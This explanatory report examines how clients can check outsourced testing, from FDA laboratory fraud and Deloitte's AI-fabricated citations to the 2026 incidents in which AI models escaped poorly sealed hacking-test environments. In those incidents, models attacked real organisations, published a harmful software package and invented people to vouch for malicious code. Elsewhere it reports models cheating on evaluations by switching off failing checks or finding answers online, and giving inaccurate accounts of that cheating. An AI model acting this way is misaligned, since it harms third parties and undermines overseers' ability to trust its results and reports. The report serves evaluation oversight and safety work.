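Manufacturers of medical devices often hire laboratories to test whether their materials irritate skin, damage cells or harm animals. The manufacturers send the results to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether they can sell the device. Although the manufacturers are the laboratories' clients, the FDA has found many of the problems with the testing.

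The FDA's *Fraudulent and Unreliable Laboratory Testing Data in Premarket Submissions* (2024) warned that a growing number of laboratories were supplying data that they had fabricated, copied from other companies' submissions or otherwise made unreliable. The agency told manufacturers to verify all outside results themselves. It acknowledged that a manufacturer may struggle to recognise data copied from an unrelated submission, since it has never seen the original. The FDA can compare submissions from many manufacturers.

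AI developers are in a similar position to the manufacturers. If an evaluator reused one developer's transcripts or expert comments in a report for another, neither developer would have both copies. A regulator or industry body could find exact copies by collecting hashes of this material from several clients, if each client first removed names, dates and run numbers in the same way.

One of the laboratories was Mid-Link, in Tianjin, China. In a letter of 26 February 2025, FDA (2025) listed cell-damage tests that gave identical or nearly identical results on different dates. Different groups of guinea pigs, also tested on different dates, had identical sets of starting weights. A study in pigs contained implausible weight gains and records of bleeding.

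Mid-Link promised an investigation that an independent third party would verify, but it did not explain the data. The FDA concluded that the laboratory had copied results or created "falsified or otherwise invalid data". It refused to accept any study from Mid-Link until the laboratory fixed the problems, and it announced the same penalty for SDWH, a laboratory in Suzhou.

The most detailed case is that of CCIC Huatongwei, also in Suzhou. The FDA inspected the laboratory in January 2025, described suspicious data in a letter that October, and gave its conclusions in a letter on 12 June 2026. In the June letter, FDA (2026) went through the laboratory's explanations one by one, so the letter is an unusually good record of how a checker can tell innocent patterns from suspicious ones.

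Guinea pigs in separate studies had the same weights before and after treatment, and sometimes the same identification numbers. The laboratory replied that it bought animals of the same breed from one supplier, selected those weighing 300 to 330 grams, and raised them in the same conditions. It also suggested that poor care might have made their weights similar.

The first part of this explanation could account for some matches. There are only 301 possible weights between 300.0 and 330.0 grams, to the nearest tenth of a gram. If all were equally likely, two groups of 20 animals would have on average 1.3 matching pairs of starting weights by chance. But if the animals' weight gains were also spread evenly over a range of 20 grams, the chance that any animal in one group would match any in the other on both starting and final weight would be less than 1%. Real weights cluster around the average,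 so the true chances would be somewhat higher. The FDA objected that similar conditions do not remove natural variation, and that poor care would probably increase it.

Other results were suspiciously uniform. In seven studies, the laboratory implanted materials in 84 rabbits, at 560 sites, and recorded no abnormal reactions. The laboratory explained that its technicians wrote "normal" if they judged that a symptom was unrelated to the material. The practice might have been honest, but the FDA rejected it. Surgery can also cause symptoms, and without a record nobody can later work out whether the surgery or the material was responsible. An AI evaluator that deletes crashes it considers irrelevant creates a similar problem for its client.

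In the handwritten records of one 13-week study, the marks and signatures for weeks 2 to 9 were identical, and only the week numbers and dates changed. The FDA concluded that the laboratory had photocopied them. The laboratory attributed another set of identical results to a pathologist who had since resigned. The FDA replied that the study's director had signed those records and remained responsible for them.

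Some of the documents CCIC Huatongwei sent in its defence came from SDWH, whose own data the FDA was already refusing to accept. A client could face a similar problem if it accepted a second organisation's endorsement of an evaluator without checking that organisation's record.

The FDA again rejected all of the laboratory's studies, even those with no known faults, until the laboratory could show that it had fixed the problems. The FDA reasoned that if a laboratory was responsible for copied or invalid data, there were no grounds to trust the rest of its work. This is much harsher than deducting money for each faulty result, and an AI client might be able to save more of the work. In the hypothetical 4,000-run contract, the developer's call records independently confirmed the 3,540 genuine runs, so the 180 copies did not make all the others worthless.

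The penalty also hurts the laboratories' clients. The FDA may be unable to authorise a device that depends on rejected data, so even an honest manufacturer can lose time and money, and patients may have to wait longer for the device.

### A government report with invented references

In December 2024 Australia's employment department hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the department's automated system for enforcing welfare recipients' obligations, such as looking for work. Deloitte had to check the system's code against the law and the department's policies, and deliver a statement of assurance and a final report with options for improvement. The price was A$440,000 (about US$290,000).

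Deloitte's final report, dated 4 July 2025, was 237 pages long. It cited academic works that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment, according to *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025).

Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, found the errors in Deloitte's report and alerted the media, according to BABL AI's *Deloitte to Refund Part of $290,000 Government Contract*. On 22 August a journalist emailed a list of errors to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025), which later released the emails. The list included two books attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither existed. The report had cited one of them on five pages. It also cited an apparently non-existent article by Carolyn Adams and gave the wrong title for an article by Terry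 Carney.

The invented books were plausible because Crawford had written blog posts with similar titles and a real book on the rule of law. A reader who knew her field might not have been suspicious, but anyone who looked for the books in a library catalogue would not have found them.

The department forwarded the list to Deloitte the same day and asked for an answer by close of business. Deloitte's staff apologised and described the errors as badly transcribed citations.

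In a letter to Australia's finance department on 2 September, Deloitte (2025) disclosed two uses of AI. The employment department had approved one, a tool based on ChatGPT that helped to analyse the welfare system's code. But just before issuing the report, Deloitte's team had also used ChatGPT and the firm's own AI tool, MyAssist, to complete and format citations and to shorten a summary of a court case. Deloitte said its staff had reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others.

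Deloitte also wrote that it had told the employment department what caused the errors. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the department, disputed this in a letter dated 8 September. She wrote that Deloitte had never told her department that AI was the cause, and asked the firm to correct its account to the finance department.

She also demanded that Deloitte repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the price. She argued that this payment had depended on a report of professional quality, and that Deloitte had admitted breaking its own policy on telling clients about its use of AI. Deloitte agreed to repay it. In an apology to the head of the department, it accepted that it had not followed "appropriate review and oversight processes".

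Deloitte delivered a corrected version on 26 September, and the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published it on 3 October. Tadros and Karp counted more than a dozen deletions of false references and footnotes, and noted that the reference list had been rewritten. On its web page *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), the department described the changes as "a small number of corrections".

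Deloitte insisted that the errors did not affect its findings or recommendations, though Rishniw had warned that they could undermine the "substance and credibility" of both. Her department nevertheless kept the report and said it had begun to act on the most urgent recommendations. It published another corrected version on 3 February 2026, so the September review had missed some errors.

By December 2025, the partner responsible for Deloitte's report was leaving the firm and the finance department was checking Deloitte's work for other agencies, according to a newspaper article reproduced in amediadragon's *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025). Officials said they might seek money beyond the refund if they found that Deloitte had broken the government's code of conduct for suppliers. Fortune (2025) also reported on suspected fabricated research in a Deloitte report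 for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador.

The false references show that nobody checked them properly before the department published the report, though they do not prove that Deloitte skipped its analysis of the code. Checking the references required no access to the welfare system. Similarly, if an AI evaluator's report identifies the transcript behind each quotation, the client can use a short program to confirm that the transcript exists and contains those words. A person would still have to judge whether the quotation supports the evaluator's conclusion.

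### Human raters who secretly use AI

Evaluators often pay people to mark a model's answers, or to attempt tasks so that the evaluators can compare human performance with and without AI. If those people secretly use a chatbot, the client pays for human work but receives work done at least partly by AI.

Participants who secretly use AI can distort a safety test. Suppose that access to a model raises novices' success rate on a laboratory-planning task by 20 percentage points. If 30% of the people who are supposed to work without AI secretly use the model and benefit as much as those given access, the measured difference falls to 14 points. The test would then understate how much the model could help a would-be attacker.

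In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West estimated that 33–46% of workers given a summarising task on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, had used a language model to do it. They based the estimate on records of workers' typing and pasting and on a program trained to recognise AI-written summaries. The study covered one small task that was particularly easy to hand to a chatbot, so the estimate does not apply to all paid raters.

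A follow-up by the same group put the share at about 30% when workers had no instructions about AI. Asking workers not to use AI and blocking copying and pasting cut that by about half. Both estimates date from 2023, when AI was less capable and less widely used, so they are a poor guide to current rates.

Detection has probably become harder. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent that answered online surveys and passed nearly all the standard questions meant to catch bots and careless respondents. The experiment showed that such cheating is possible but did not measure how common it is. Typing records can also mislead, because a rater can retype a chatbot's answer by hand, and an honest rater may paste in notes written elsewhere.

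For high-stakes tests, an evaluator can have people work under supervision on computers that block AI tools. This costs more and limits who can take part. For remote work, the evaluator can at least state the rules clearly, pay enough for careful work, and record how it looked for AI use.

### What each warning sign can and cannot prove

Each pattern in these cases can have an innocent explanation, so a client should look for evidence that would differ if that explanation were false.

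| Warning sign | Case that shows it | Possible innocent explanations | What an AI client can check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | Matching animal weights and photocopied records at CCIC Huatongwei | Files delivered twice after a restart, very short answers, or measurements with few possible values | Whether start times, full transcripts and the developer's call records also match |
| Impossible timing | Four USIS employees who released 13,113 reports in a week | Bulk sign-off after earlier reading, automatic release, a shared account or a wrong clock | When each file was opened, who used the account, and whether reviewers found planted problems |
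| Unverifiable citations | Non-existent books and articles in Deloitte's report | A typing error, a changed title, an unpublished source, or records that nobody had to keep | Whether the evaluator can supply the source, and whether it supports the claim |
| Uniform results | No recorded reactions at 560 implant sites at CCIC Huatongwei | Similar test subjects, rounding, a narrow rule about what to record, or a test that is too easy or too hard | The unrounded results, the recording rules and a repeat of a random sample |

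## What did the 2026 test-environment failures reveal about client checks?

Irregular tests AI models' hacking abilities for several large developers. Unlike USIS, which allegedly billed for reviews that never happened, Irregular appears to have carried out the evaluations its clients ordered. But some of its test machines had a working internet connection, which the clients thought was closed and had not checked. By late July 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google had used it to break into real organisations' systems.

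### What the clients thought they had ordered

The tests were "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to find secret information hidden on another machine. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), its instructions told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but did not specify which systems the model was allowed to attack.

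In one exercise, Irregular's fictional target had the same name as a real website. The model attacked the real site in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Irregular explains in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it normally checks whether a name is in use, but missed this little-known site. The open connection was the more basic fault, because the other two incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July did not depend on a shared name.

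Anthropic describes the cause both as a misconfiguration and as a "misunderstanding" with Irregular. Under a contract, these would be different failures. If the companies had agreed in writing on a sealed environment and Irregular had supplied an open one, the work would not have met the specification and Anthropic could have rejected it. If they had never agreed on whether the environment should be sealed, the specification would have been incomplete and Anthropic would share the fault.

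The contract is private, and some evidence supports each explanation. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said in November that the tests had run without their isolation controls configured, and that the company fixed this the same day (EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026)). But Irregular plans a clearer process for agreeing each test's set-up with its clients, which suggests the old process was not fully clear.

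If the contract did require a sealed environment, every run with internet access failed to meet that requirement, including those in which the model attacked nobody. A model with internet access could look up information or download tools that it was supposed to do without, so its score might be wrong too. Neither Anthropic's July report nor Irregular's account gives the number of runs with internet access.

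### Six months without detection

The dates below come from Anthropic, OpenAI (2026), Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) for Meta, and Business Standard's *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known autonomous breakout by Google's AI* (2026) for Google.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacks a real system during one of Irregular's tests |
| April | The earliest of the three incidents that Anthropic later disclosed in July takes place |
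| May | Google's Gemini enters three organisations' systems during a test |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the separate Hugging Face incident, which did not involve Irregular |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts to review its own transcripts, finds signs of internet access and halts all its hacking evaluations |
| 24 July | Anthropic identifies three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and begins contacting the three organisations its models had attacked |
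| 29 July | Irregular notifies OpenAI |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its findings |
| 4 August | OpenAI discloses its incident |
| 5 August | Meta discloses its incident |
| August | Anthropic discovers the January incident |
| 18 September | The Wall Street Journal reports Google's incident |

Anthropic found the problem within a day of starting to look, but it looked only because another company had disclosed a different failure. None of the three affected organisations had raised the alarm, and the two that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed the intrusion.

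OpenAI's and Meta's incidents resembled Anthropic's first incident. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Meta's model was supposed to hack a fictitious company but broke into a real one whose website used the same name. Irregular says its audit traced all its clients' disclosures to the same underlying issue. If so, a check by any one of the four developers could have exposed a fault that also affected the other three.

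Google took the longest to disclose its incident. Irregular says it notified all the relevant developers in late July, but Google disclosed nothing until the Wall Street Journal asked about the incident, roughly seven weeks later. According to Rediff's *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (2026), Google's explanation was that the model had done no damage and had stopped when it detected its mistake.

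### Why reading transcripts was a poor check

Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. It found three incidents, which involved six of those runs, or about one in 23,500.

A client that read a random sample of 299 runs, enough to detect a 1% defect rate, would have had about a 1.3% chance of seeing any of the six. If it read a share f of all the runs, its chance of missing all six would be about (1 − f)^6. To reduce that chance to 5%, it would have to read 1 − 0.05^(1/6), or about 39%, of the runs. That is some 55,400 runs, which would take one person more than four years of full-time work at ten minutes each. Ten minutes may be too little, since the models worked for between 10 and 34 hours in the runs that led to incidents.

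Even a sample that large would have been more likely to include some incidents than others. It would have had an 86% chance of including at least one of the four runs that attacked the real website. In a different incident, which happened in a single run, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that 15 real systems installed. The sample would have had only a 39% chance of including that run.

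Irregular gives several reasons why the problem was hard to spot. A typical project involves thousands of simulated attacks, and the company usually has 48 to 72 hours to deliver results. Incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, often after hundreds of steps. The logs are also full of hostile-looking activity because the models are supposed to be hacking something. Ordinary security software flags the attacks the test requires, so one more attack does not stand out.

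This explains why people reading the logs might miss an incident, but not why nobody tested the connection. No traffic should leave a sealed environment, so a monitor can check only where the model's traffic goes and ignore what the model is doing. Before the first run, someone could also have tried to reach an outside address from each test machine. That takes minutes and would have revealed the open connection even if no model had ever used it.

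Anthropic makes much the same criticism of itself and Irregular. It says that checking every route to the internet before the tests, watching the logs live, and reading transcripts or network logs more thoroughly could have exposed the fault sooner or made the incidents less likely. Checking the routes beforehand would have taken the least effort, and it is the only one of the three that could have prevented the incidents without anyone having to recognise an attack in progress.

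### A wider search and a fourth incident

The first review relied on an AI agent to search for relevant runs, and the agent overlooked a set that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered the gap in August, while gathering transcripts for METR to examine, and found the January incident in the overlooked set. This brought the total to four incidents in seven runs.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests that had nothing to do with hacking. The search had two stages:

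1. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9% of the total.
2. Claude reviewed those 9.2 million. It found the four known incidents again, and no others of similar or worse severity.

One person working full-time would need more than 700 years to read the 9.2 million transcripts at ten minutes each. An AI reviewer was the only practical choice, so the reassuring result depends on how reliably the reviewer recognises misbehaviour.

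The first review left out some transcripts because Anthropic did not have a complete list of the runs that had internet access. If the harness had recorded each run's actual network access, Anthropic could have produced that list with a simple query. Instead, it had to identify the runs by searching hundreds of millions of transcripts. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that hardly any other developer could afford a search on this scale. A government or small company that had bought tests from the same evaluator would be even less able to check for itself.

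### The UK institute's open test

Britain's AI Security Institute had a similar incident in the same month and caught it within days. It was running the tests itself, without a contractor, and had deliberately given the models internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the developers' filters against misuse.

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models. In ten of those runs, models took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, a model tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. The project's human maintainer refused the code.

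The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the model's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had stopped every run and isolated the machines. According to Out-Law, a legal news service, the institute cut off all users' access to the models later that day and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre.

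The institute had some advantages over Irregular's clients. It used its own machines, so its security staff could see the outgoing traffic without asking a contractor. Misbehaviour was also far more common. Ten of the 122 runs were bad, so a random sample of 31 transcripts would have had a 95% chance of including at least one.

But the detection was also partly lucky. The alert came from general security monitoring because the institute had no system for watching the evaluation itself. A model that caused no unusual traffic might have gone unnoticed for longer. OpenAI says the institute did not tell it about the two actions by its model until 3 August.

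The institute chose to give the models internet access but did not say what they could use it for. The instructions did list the simulated networks that were in scope and several systems that were not. In some runs, faulty instructions also led the model to treat the task as unsolvable within its limits. A contract that permits internet access therefore needs to specify which outside services the model may use and for what purpose. It should also require the evaluator to show that the task can be solved within those limits.

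### How each party explained the failure

Anthropic wrote that it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". OpenAI attributed its incident to a misconfiguration at Irregular, but promised to review its own arrangements with outside testers. Meta also blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular (The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026)). Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said the company's model had "acted appropriately" and that Irregular had changed its testing processes.

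Irregular called the internet access unintentional and blamed "human oversight" for the name clash. It also wrote that the case revealed nothing particularly notable about any model's behaviour. Irregular may believe this, but it is also what the developers who pay it would like to hear.

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, but it no longer holds that view. In September, after rerunning parts of the transcripts with altered evidence, it concluded that its models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It also admitted relying too heavily on the models' own statements about what they believed. METR is investigating under an agreement that gives it access to transcripts and staff for at least eight weeks.

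US Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester rejected the misconfiguration as an excuse. In a letter to Meta's chief executive on 7 August, she asked what isolation standards Meta sets for such tests, whether its staff watched them live, and exactly when it first detected the activity. All three questions concern Meta's checks on its contractor, which Meta would be responsible for even if Irregular alone had misconfigured the machines.

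The developers also had a particular reason to check. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour, but it ran these models without those safeguards to measure the models' full ability. That left Irregular's containment as the main barrier between the models and the internet.

### Contract terms proposed afterwards

Even after the disclosures, it was hard to tell how widespread the fault was. Irregular traces it to a single evaluation scenario, while Anthropic writes that each of its first three incidents involved a different one. The companies may be using "scenario" differently, but a client needs a more precise answer to know which of its own results are unreliable.

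A commentary in SC Media, a publication for security professionals, argues that testing contracts cover the specific job but neglect the infrastructure behind it. It proposes three additions.

| Contract term | What the evaluator would have to do | What it could have changed in the Irregular case |
|---|---|---|
| Run record | Keep a dated entry for each run, with the harness version, model, safeguards, permitted targets, actual network access and location of the evidence | Anthropic could have listed every run with an open connection, including the one from January |
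| Infrastructure notice | Warn every client whose runs used a faulty shared component, even if the fault came to light in another client's test | OpenAI, Meta and Google would have had a contractual right to the warnings they received in late July |
| Retrospective mapping | On request, match a client's past runs with the faulty configuration and report the result | Each client could have found out how many of its scores came from the open environment |

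The run record is the most useful of the three because the other two depend on it. It has to show what the test machine could reach. If Irregular's harness had copied "no internet access" from the test plan, every record would have been wrong. The harness should instead try to reach an outside address at the start of each run and save the result.

The notice would cover only material faults in a configuration, harness or shared service that the client's own runs had used, so clients would not hear about every minor bug. It would list the affected runs and their dates, the control that failed, and any outside activity. It would also identify the evidence the evaluator had examined and the evidence still missing.

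Irregular warned OpenAI two days after hearing from Anthropic, so a formal duty might not have made the warning faster. Large developers can expect prompt warnings because they are valuable clients. The commentary argues that a right to mapping would give smaller clients the same direct answer.

### Cost and confidentiality

Run records take little work or storage if the harness writes them automatically. At five kilobytes each, records for all 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first review would take up about 700 megabytes. Creating them afterwards is much harder. According to the commentary, the evaluator may have deleted the logs or changed a configuration without noting which tests used it, and the team that ran the test may know little about the harness.

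Storing the full evidence costs more, especially for runs that last more than a day, but evidence kept only briefly could be gone before anyone discovers an incident. Anthropic found the January incident at least six months after it happened. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by an executive of the security company Mitiga, lists other long delays, including 84 days before OpenAI told Australia about a breach. An evaluator could reasonably keep the small run records for several years and the full transcripts and network logs for at least one year.

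Confidentiality is harder to manage, because an evaluator's clients are often competitors. A notice could reveal that a rival had tested an unreleased model in a certain week, or identify a victim whose systems are still vulnerable. Irregular says it delayed its account until the relevant clients had commented publicly. It wants clients and evaluators to agree in advance on how to share transcripts after an incident.

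Much of this problem disappears if the client receives its run records with the rest of the work. The evaluator then only has to announce that, for example, version 3.2 of its harness had an open connection between two dates. Each client can check its own runs without learning anything about other clients' runs. Clients don't have to trust the evaluator to identify the affected runs honestly, although they still have to trust that the records are accurate. Daily hashes would make it hard for the evaluator to alter the records later.

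A duty to give notice also creates a bad incentive, because it begins only when the evaluator knows about the fault. An evaluator might not look very hard if finding a fault means warning all its clients and perhaps repeating work for each of them. Requiring a connection test in every run record makes it difficult to stay unaware of a fault. The contract could also penalize hiding a fault much more heavily than having one.

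### Changes since the summer

Irregular said it would recheck its fictional names before each run, have people review more of the models' activity, and set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* noted that the company gave few details of how it had fixed the original problem. Irregular also promised a white paper on how to run such tests securely, and OpenAI said it would take part. The paper does not appear to have come out by early December.

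Outside evaluators must now meet Anthropic's requirements before they run its unreleased models without the usual safeguards against hacking. OpenAI's promised review covers how it agrees on the scope of a test, decides on internet access, sets rules for isolation and monitoring, and learns of incidents.

The UK institute paused its highest-risk hacking evaluations. It resumed most of its work around 1 October, after tightening internet access, introducing live monitoring and changing how it designs tests (AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026)).

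On 16 October, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and two security agencies published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate advanced AI agents. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that operators should expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations. Operators should block all network access except to approved addresses, and route that traffic through a monitored gateway. Before restarting agents after an incident, they should confirm that the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown controls work (The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*).

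*Securing AI testing environments*, Australia's guidance of 12 November, warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. Anthropic thought clearer instructions about which systems were in scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. But when Anthropic replayed Claude Mythos 5's run with stronger hints that the targets were real, the model usually kept taking harmful actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

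A client can turn much of this voluntary guidance into acceptance criteria. In the 4,000-run example contract, the test plan could list the outside addresses the models may reach. The client could then pay the $200,000 for run records and transcripts only if each record includes a connection test, made at the start of the run, that found no other address within reach.

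## Where is it hard to inspect evaluation outputs?

Much of what an evaluation produces is harder to check than a connection test, where the test machine either reached an outside address or didn't. A transcript may be too long to read, give away secret test questions or describe how to make a weapon. Some findings rest on expert opinion, and others on a model that nobody can run any more.

### Transcripts that are too long to read

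A score can't replace the transcripts, because the same score can have different causes. Jerome Wynne and Cozmin Ududec of AISI analysed 6,390 transcripts for *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* (2025). One model refused roughly 30% of its tasks through the tool meant for submitting answers. Anyone who saw only its pass rate could have mistaken those refusals for a lack of ability.

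A single transcript can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, according to Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts*. A person would need about 15 hours to read one of 300,000 tokens, or about 225,000 words. Evaluators therefore use AI models to read transcripts and flag the ones that a person should look at. Transluce offers a tool for this called Docent. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes another, Inspect Scout, which AISI built with Meridian Labs.

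CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes the US agency's tool. Three AI models read each transcript, along with a list of known ways to cheat, examples of what does and doesn't count as cheating, the original score and the intended solution. Each model gives its reasons, the relevant message numbers and a confidence from 1 to 10. CAISI counts a detection if the average confidence is at least 5.

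When CAISI ran the tool on its past evaluations, it found three runs in which OpenAI's GPT-5 had solved a hacking challenge by finding the answer or a walkthrough online. It also found five software tasks that another OpenAI model, o4-mini, had passed without properly fixing the fault. In one, the model had switched off the failing check. People confirmed every successful case of cheating, but CAISI warns that the tool may have missed others.

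*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI reviewers sometimes start doing the task instead of judging it, or describe events that never happened. It recommends splitting up long transcripts and making the reviewer cite the passage behind each finding. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* similarly warns Docent users that a model asked to compare two transcripts will probably come up with a difference, whether or not there is a real one.

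*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI reviewers make mistakes. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 looked for four kinds of flaw in tests of AI agents, and people then checked 742 of their verdicts.

| Flaw in the test | Flawed transcripts caught by GPT-5.4 | Caught by Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4's flags that were right | Sonnet 4.6's flags that were right |
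|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model could get at the answer | 70% | 42% | 39% | 62% |
| The required answer format was unclear | 25% | 45% | 37% | 31% |
| The model could pass by guessing | 93% | 44% | 62% | 69% |
| A tool or the test machine was broken | 74% | 17% | 16% | 12% |

These estimates are rough. The 74% for broken tools, for example, has a 95% interval of 42% to 100%. The people who checked the verdicts could also see what the AI had decided, which may have influenced them. Many false alarms came from missing context. In one test, the model being tested has to install software, and GPT-5.4 often reported the missing software as a fault. Mohl and colleagues didn't try to get the best performance from the reviewing models, and newer models may do better. Dubois and colleagues advise measuring the errors again whenever the reviewing model changes.

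Suppose the model could get at the answer in 200 of the example contract's 4,000 runs. At the rates for GPT-5.4, the reviewer would flag 140 of them and miss 60. It would also wrongly flag 608 of the other 3,800, because it clears only 84% of sound transcripts. Someone would have to read all 748 flagged transcripts to find the 140.

The client can try to correct the total for these errors. If the reviewer catches a share a of flawed transcripts, clears a share b of sound ones, and flags a share f of all transcripts, the true share of flawed ones is (f + b − 1) ÷ (a + b − 1). Here f is 18.7%, and the formula gives the correct 5%. But the result is very sensitive to b. Across the 95% interval for b, from 82% to 86%, the same 748 flags would imply a true share anywhere from 1.3% to 8.4%. A reviewer with these error rates can help find flawed runs but gives a poor estimate of how many there are.

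Two other measurements look better, but both have limitations. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), people checked samples of Docent's flags on three tests and agreed with 87–100% of them. The paper didn't measure how much Docent missed, because that is much harder to check in long transcripts. METR's *MALT* (2025) tested AI reviewers on known cases of cheating and deliberate underperformance. The best caught 80–90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of sound runs. In most of those cases, however, METR had told the model to misbehave, and the resulting misbehavior was often obvious. METR also thinks some underperformance probably leaves no trace in a transcript.

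Asking a model what it did can't replace reading the transcripts. Every model tested for AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* tried to cheat in some runs. When AISI asked about the cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it. AISI still has staff review transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability result.

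For now, the best approach is for people to read everything the AI flags and a random sample of the rest. In the example, reading 200 of the 3,252 unflagged transcripts would give a 98% chance of including at least one of the 60 the AI missed.

The client should also avoid having a model review its own transcripts, because Dubois and colleagues note that models sometimes favour their own outputs or those of similar models. Using another company's model can mean sending transcripts of an unreleased model to a competitor. The client can avoid this by running a downloadable model on its own machines.

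### Test questions that must stay secret

A model trained on the test questions could get a higher score without becoming more capable, so an evaluator has good reason to hide them from the developer. Leaving the exact questions out of the training data isn't enough, because a developer could use them to generate similar ones. The AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?* concludes that evaluators can substantially reduce this risk only by withholding a large proportion of their questions. (AAIMES is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.)

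Details of the method can be as valuable as the questions. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen, whose cars recognised the official US emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. An AI developer wouldn't need to detect the test, because it usually knows when one is taking place and controls the model throughout.

But a client that can't see the questions can't tell whether they are any good, and widely used tests have turned out to contain many broken tasks. The developer may also have useful advice. Bucknall and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying that, after an early audit by ARC (now METR), it realised it could have helped ARC find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about the approach.

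METR had 10,919 MALT transcripts from 403 tasks, but it released only the 7,179 from the 169 tasks that were already public. Outsiders can learn a lot from these transcripts, but the public tasks aren't a random sample, so they may not reveal the faults in the secret ones. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* suggests sharing a representative subset instead. CAISI also gives an example of how disclosure can help. After people discovered that models could find the answers to a popular coding test in the software's version history, they used published transcripts to work out how much this had affected the rankings.

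After the scored runs in the example contract, the two sides could pick 80 of the 400 hashed tasks at random. The evaluator would disclose them with their transcripts and never use them again. If the client found no broken tasks among the 80, it could be 95% confident that at most 13 of the 400 were broken. At the contract's price of $100 a task, replacing the 80 would cost $8,000.

The evaluator might prefer to disclose nothing until the whole test is out of date. The client could then inspect every task, but probably long after the deadline for accepting the work. The client would need to hold back part of the payment until it could inspect the tasks, or have a neutral reviewer look at them while they are still secret.

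### Tests that leave no log with the developer

An evaluator gains little by withholding its question files if the model runs on the developer's servers, because every question passes through those servers. For this reason, the creators of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3 model only on a "semi-private" set of questions and kept their fully private set for other uses.

Under zero data retention, the developer agrees not to keep the evaluator's questions or the model's replies. This protects the test, but it also removes much of the developer's own record of calls, which is the best evidence for checking whether the evaluator invented runs. Token counts kept for billing could still show that the runs took place, but not what the evaluator asked. If a model attacked a real system during the test, as in the Irregular incidents, the developer would have no transcripts of its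 own to search.

The evaluator has to trust the developer's claim that it kept no data from the evaluation. In March 2025, Bucknall and colleagues knew of no work on a cryptographic guarantee that a company wasn't logging an evaluator's questions. They also couldn't tell whether any outside evaluations used zero data retention, though OpenAI has since said it sometimes agrees to this.

Signed receipts could recover some of the lost evidence. For each call, the evaluator would send a random number along with the question. The developer's server would then:

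1. hash the question, the reply and the random number together;
2. sign the hash, the time and the model version, and send this receipt to the evaluator;
3. keep the hash and delete everything else.

The random number prevents guessing, as it does in the daily hashes. In a dispute, the evaluator would show its transcripts, random numbers and receipts to a neutral reviewer, who could confirm that the developer's model had written those replies. The hashes for all 240,000 calls in the example contract would take up less than eight megabytes. The evaluator would still have to trust the developer to carry out the third step.

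### Hazardous and classified results

Transcripts from a biology test may contain instructions that would help someone make a weapon. Each extra copy increases the risk of a leak, so even an honest evaluator may refuse to send the transcripts to the client.

Secrecy law can also prevent a developer from inspecting the outputs of tests for nuclear weapons knowledge. The US Atomic Energy Act treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. A developer could therefore pay government specialists to test its model and have no right to read what the model wrote. If the specialists could report only that the model had crossed a danger threshold, the developer would struggle to fix the problem or dispute the finding.

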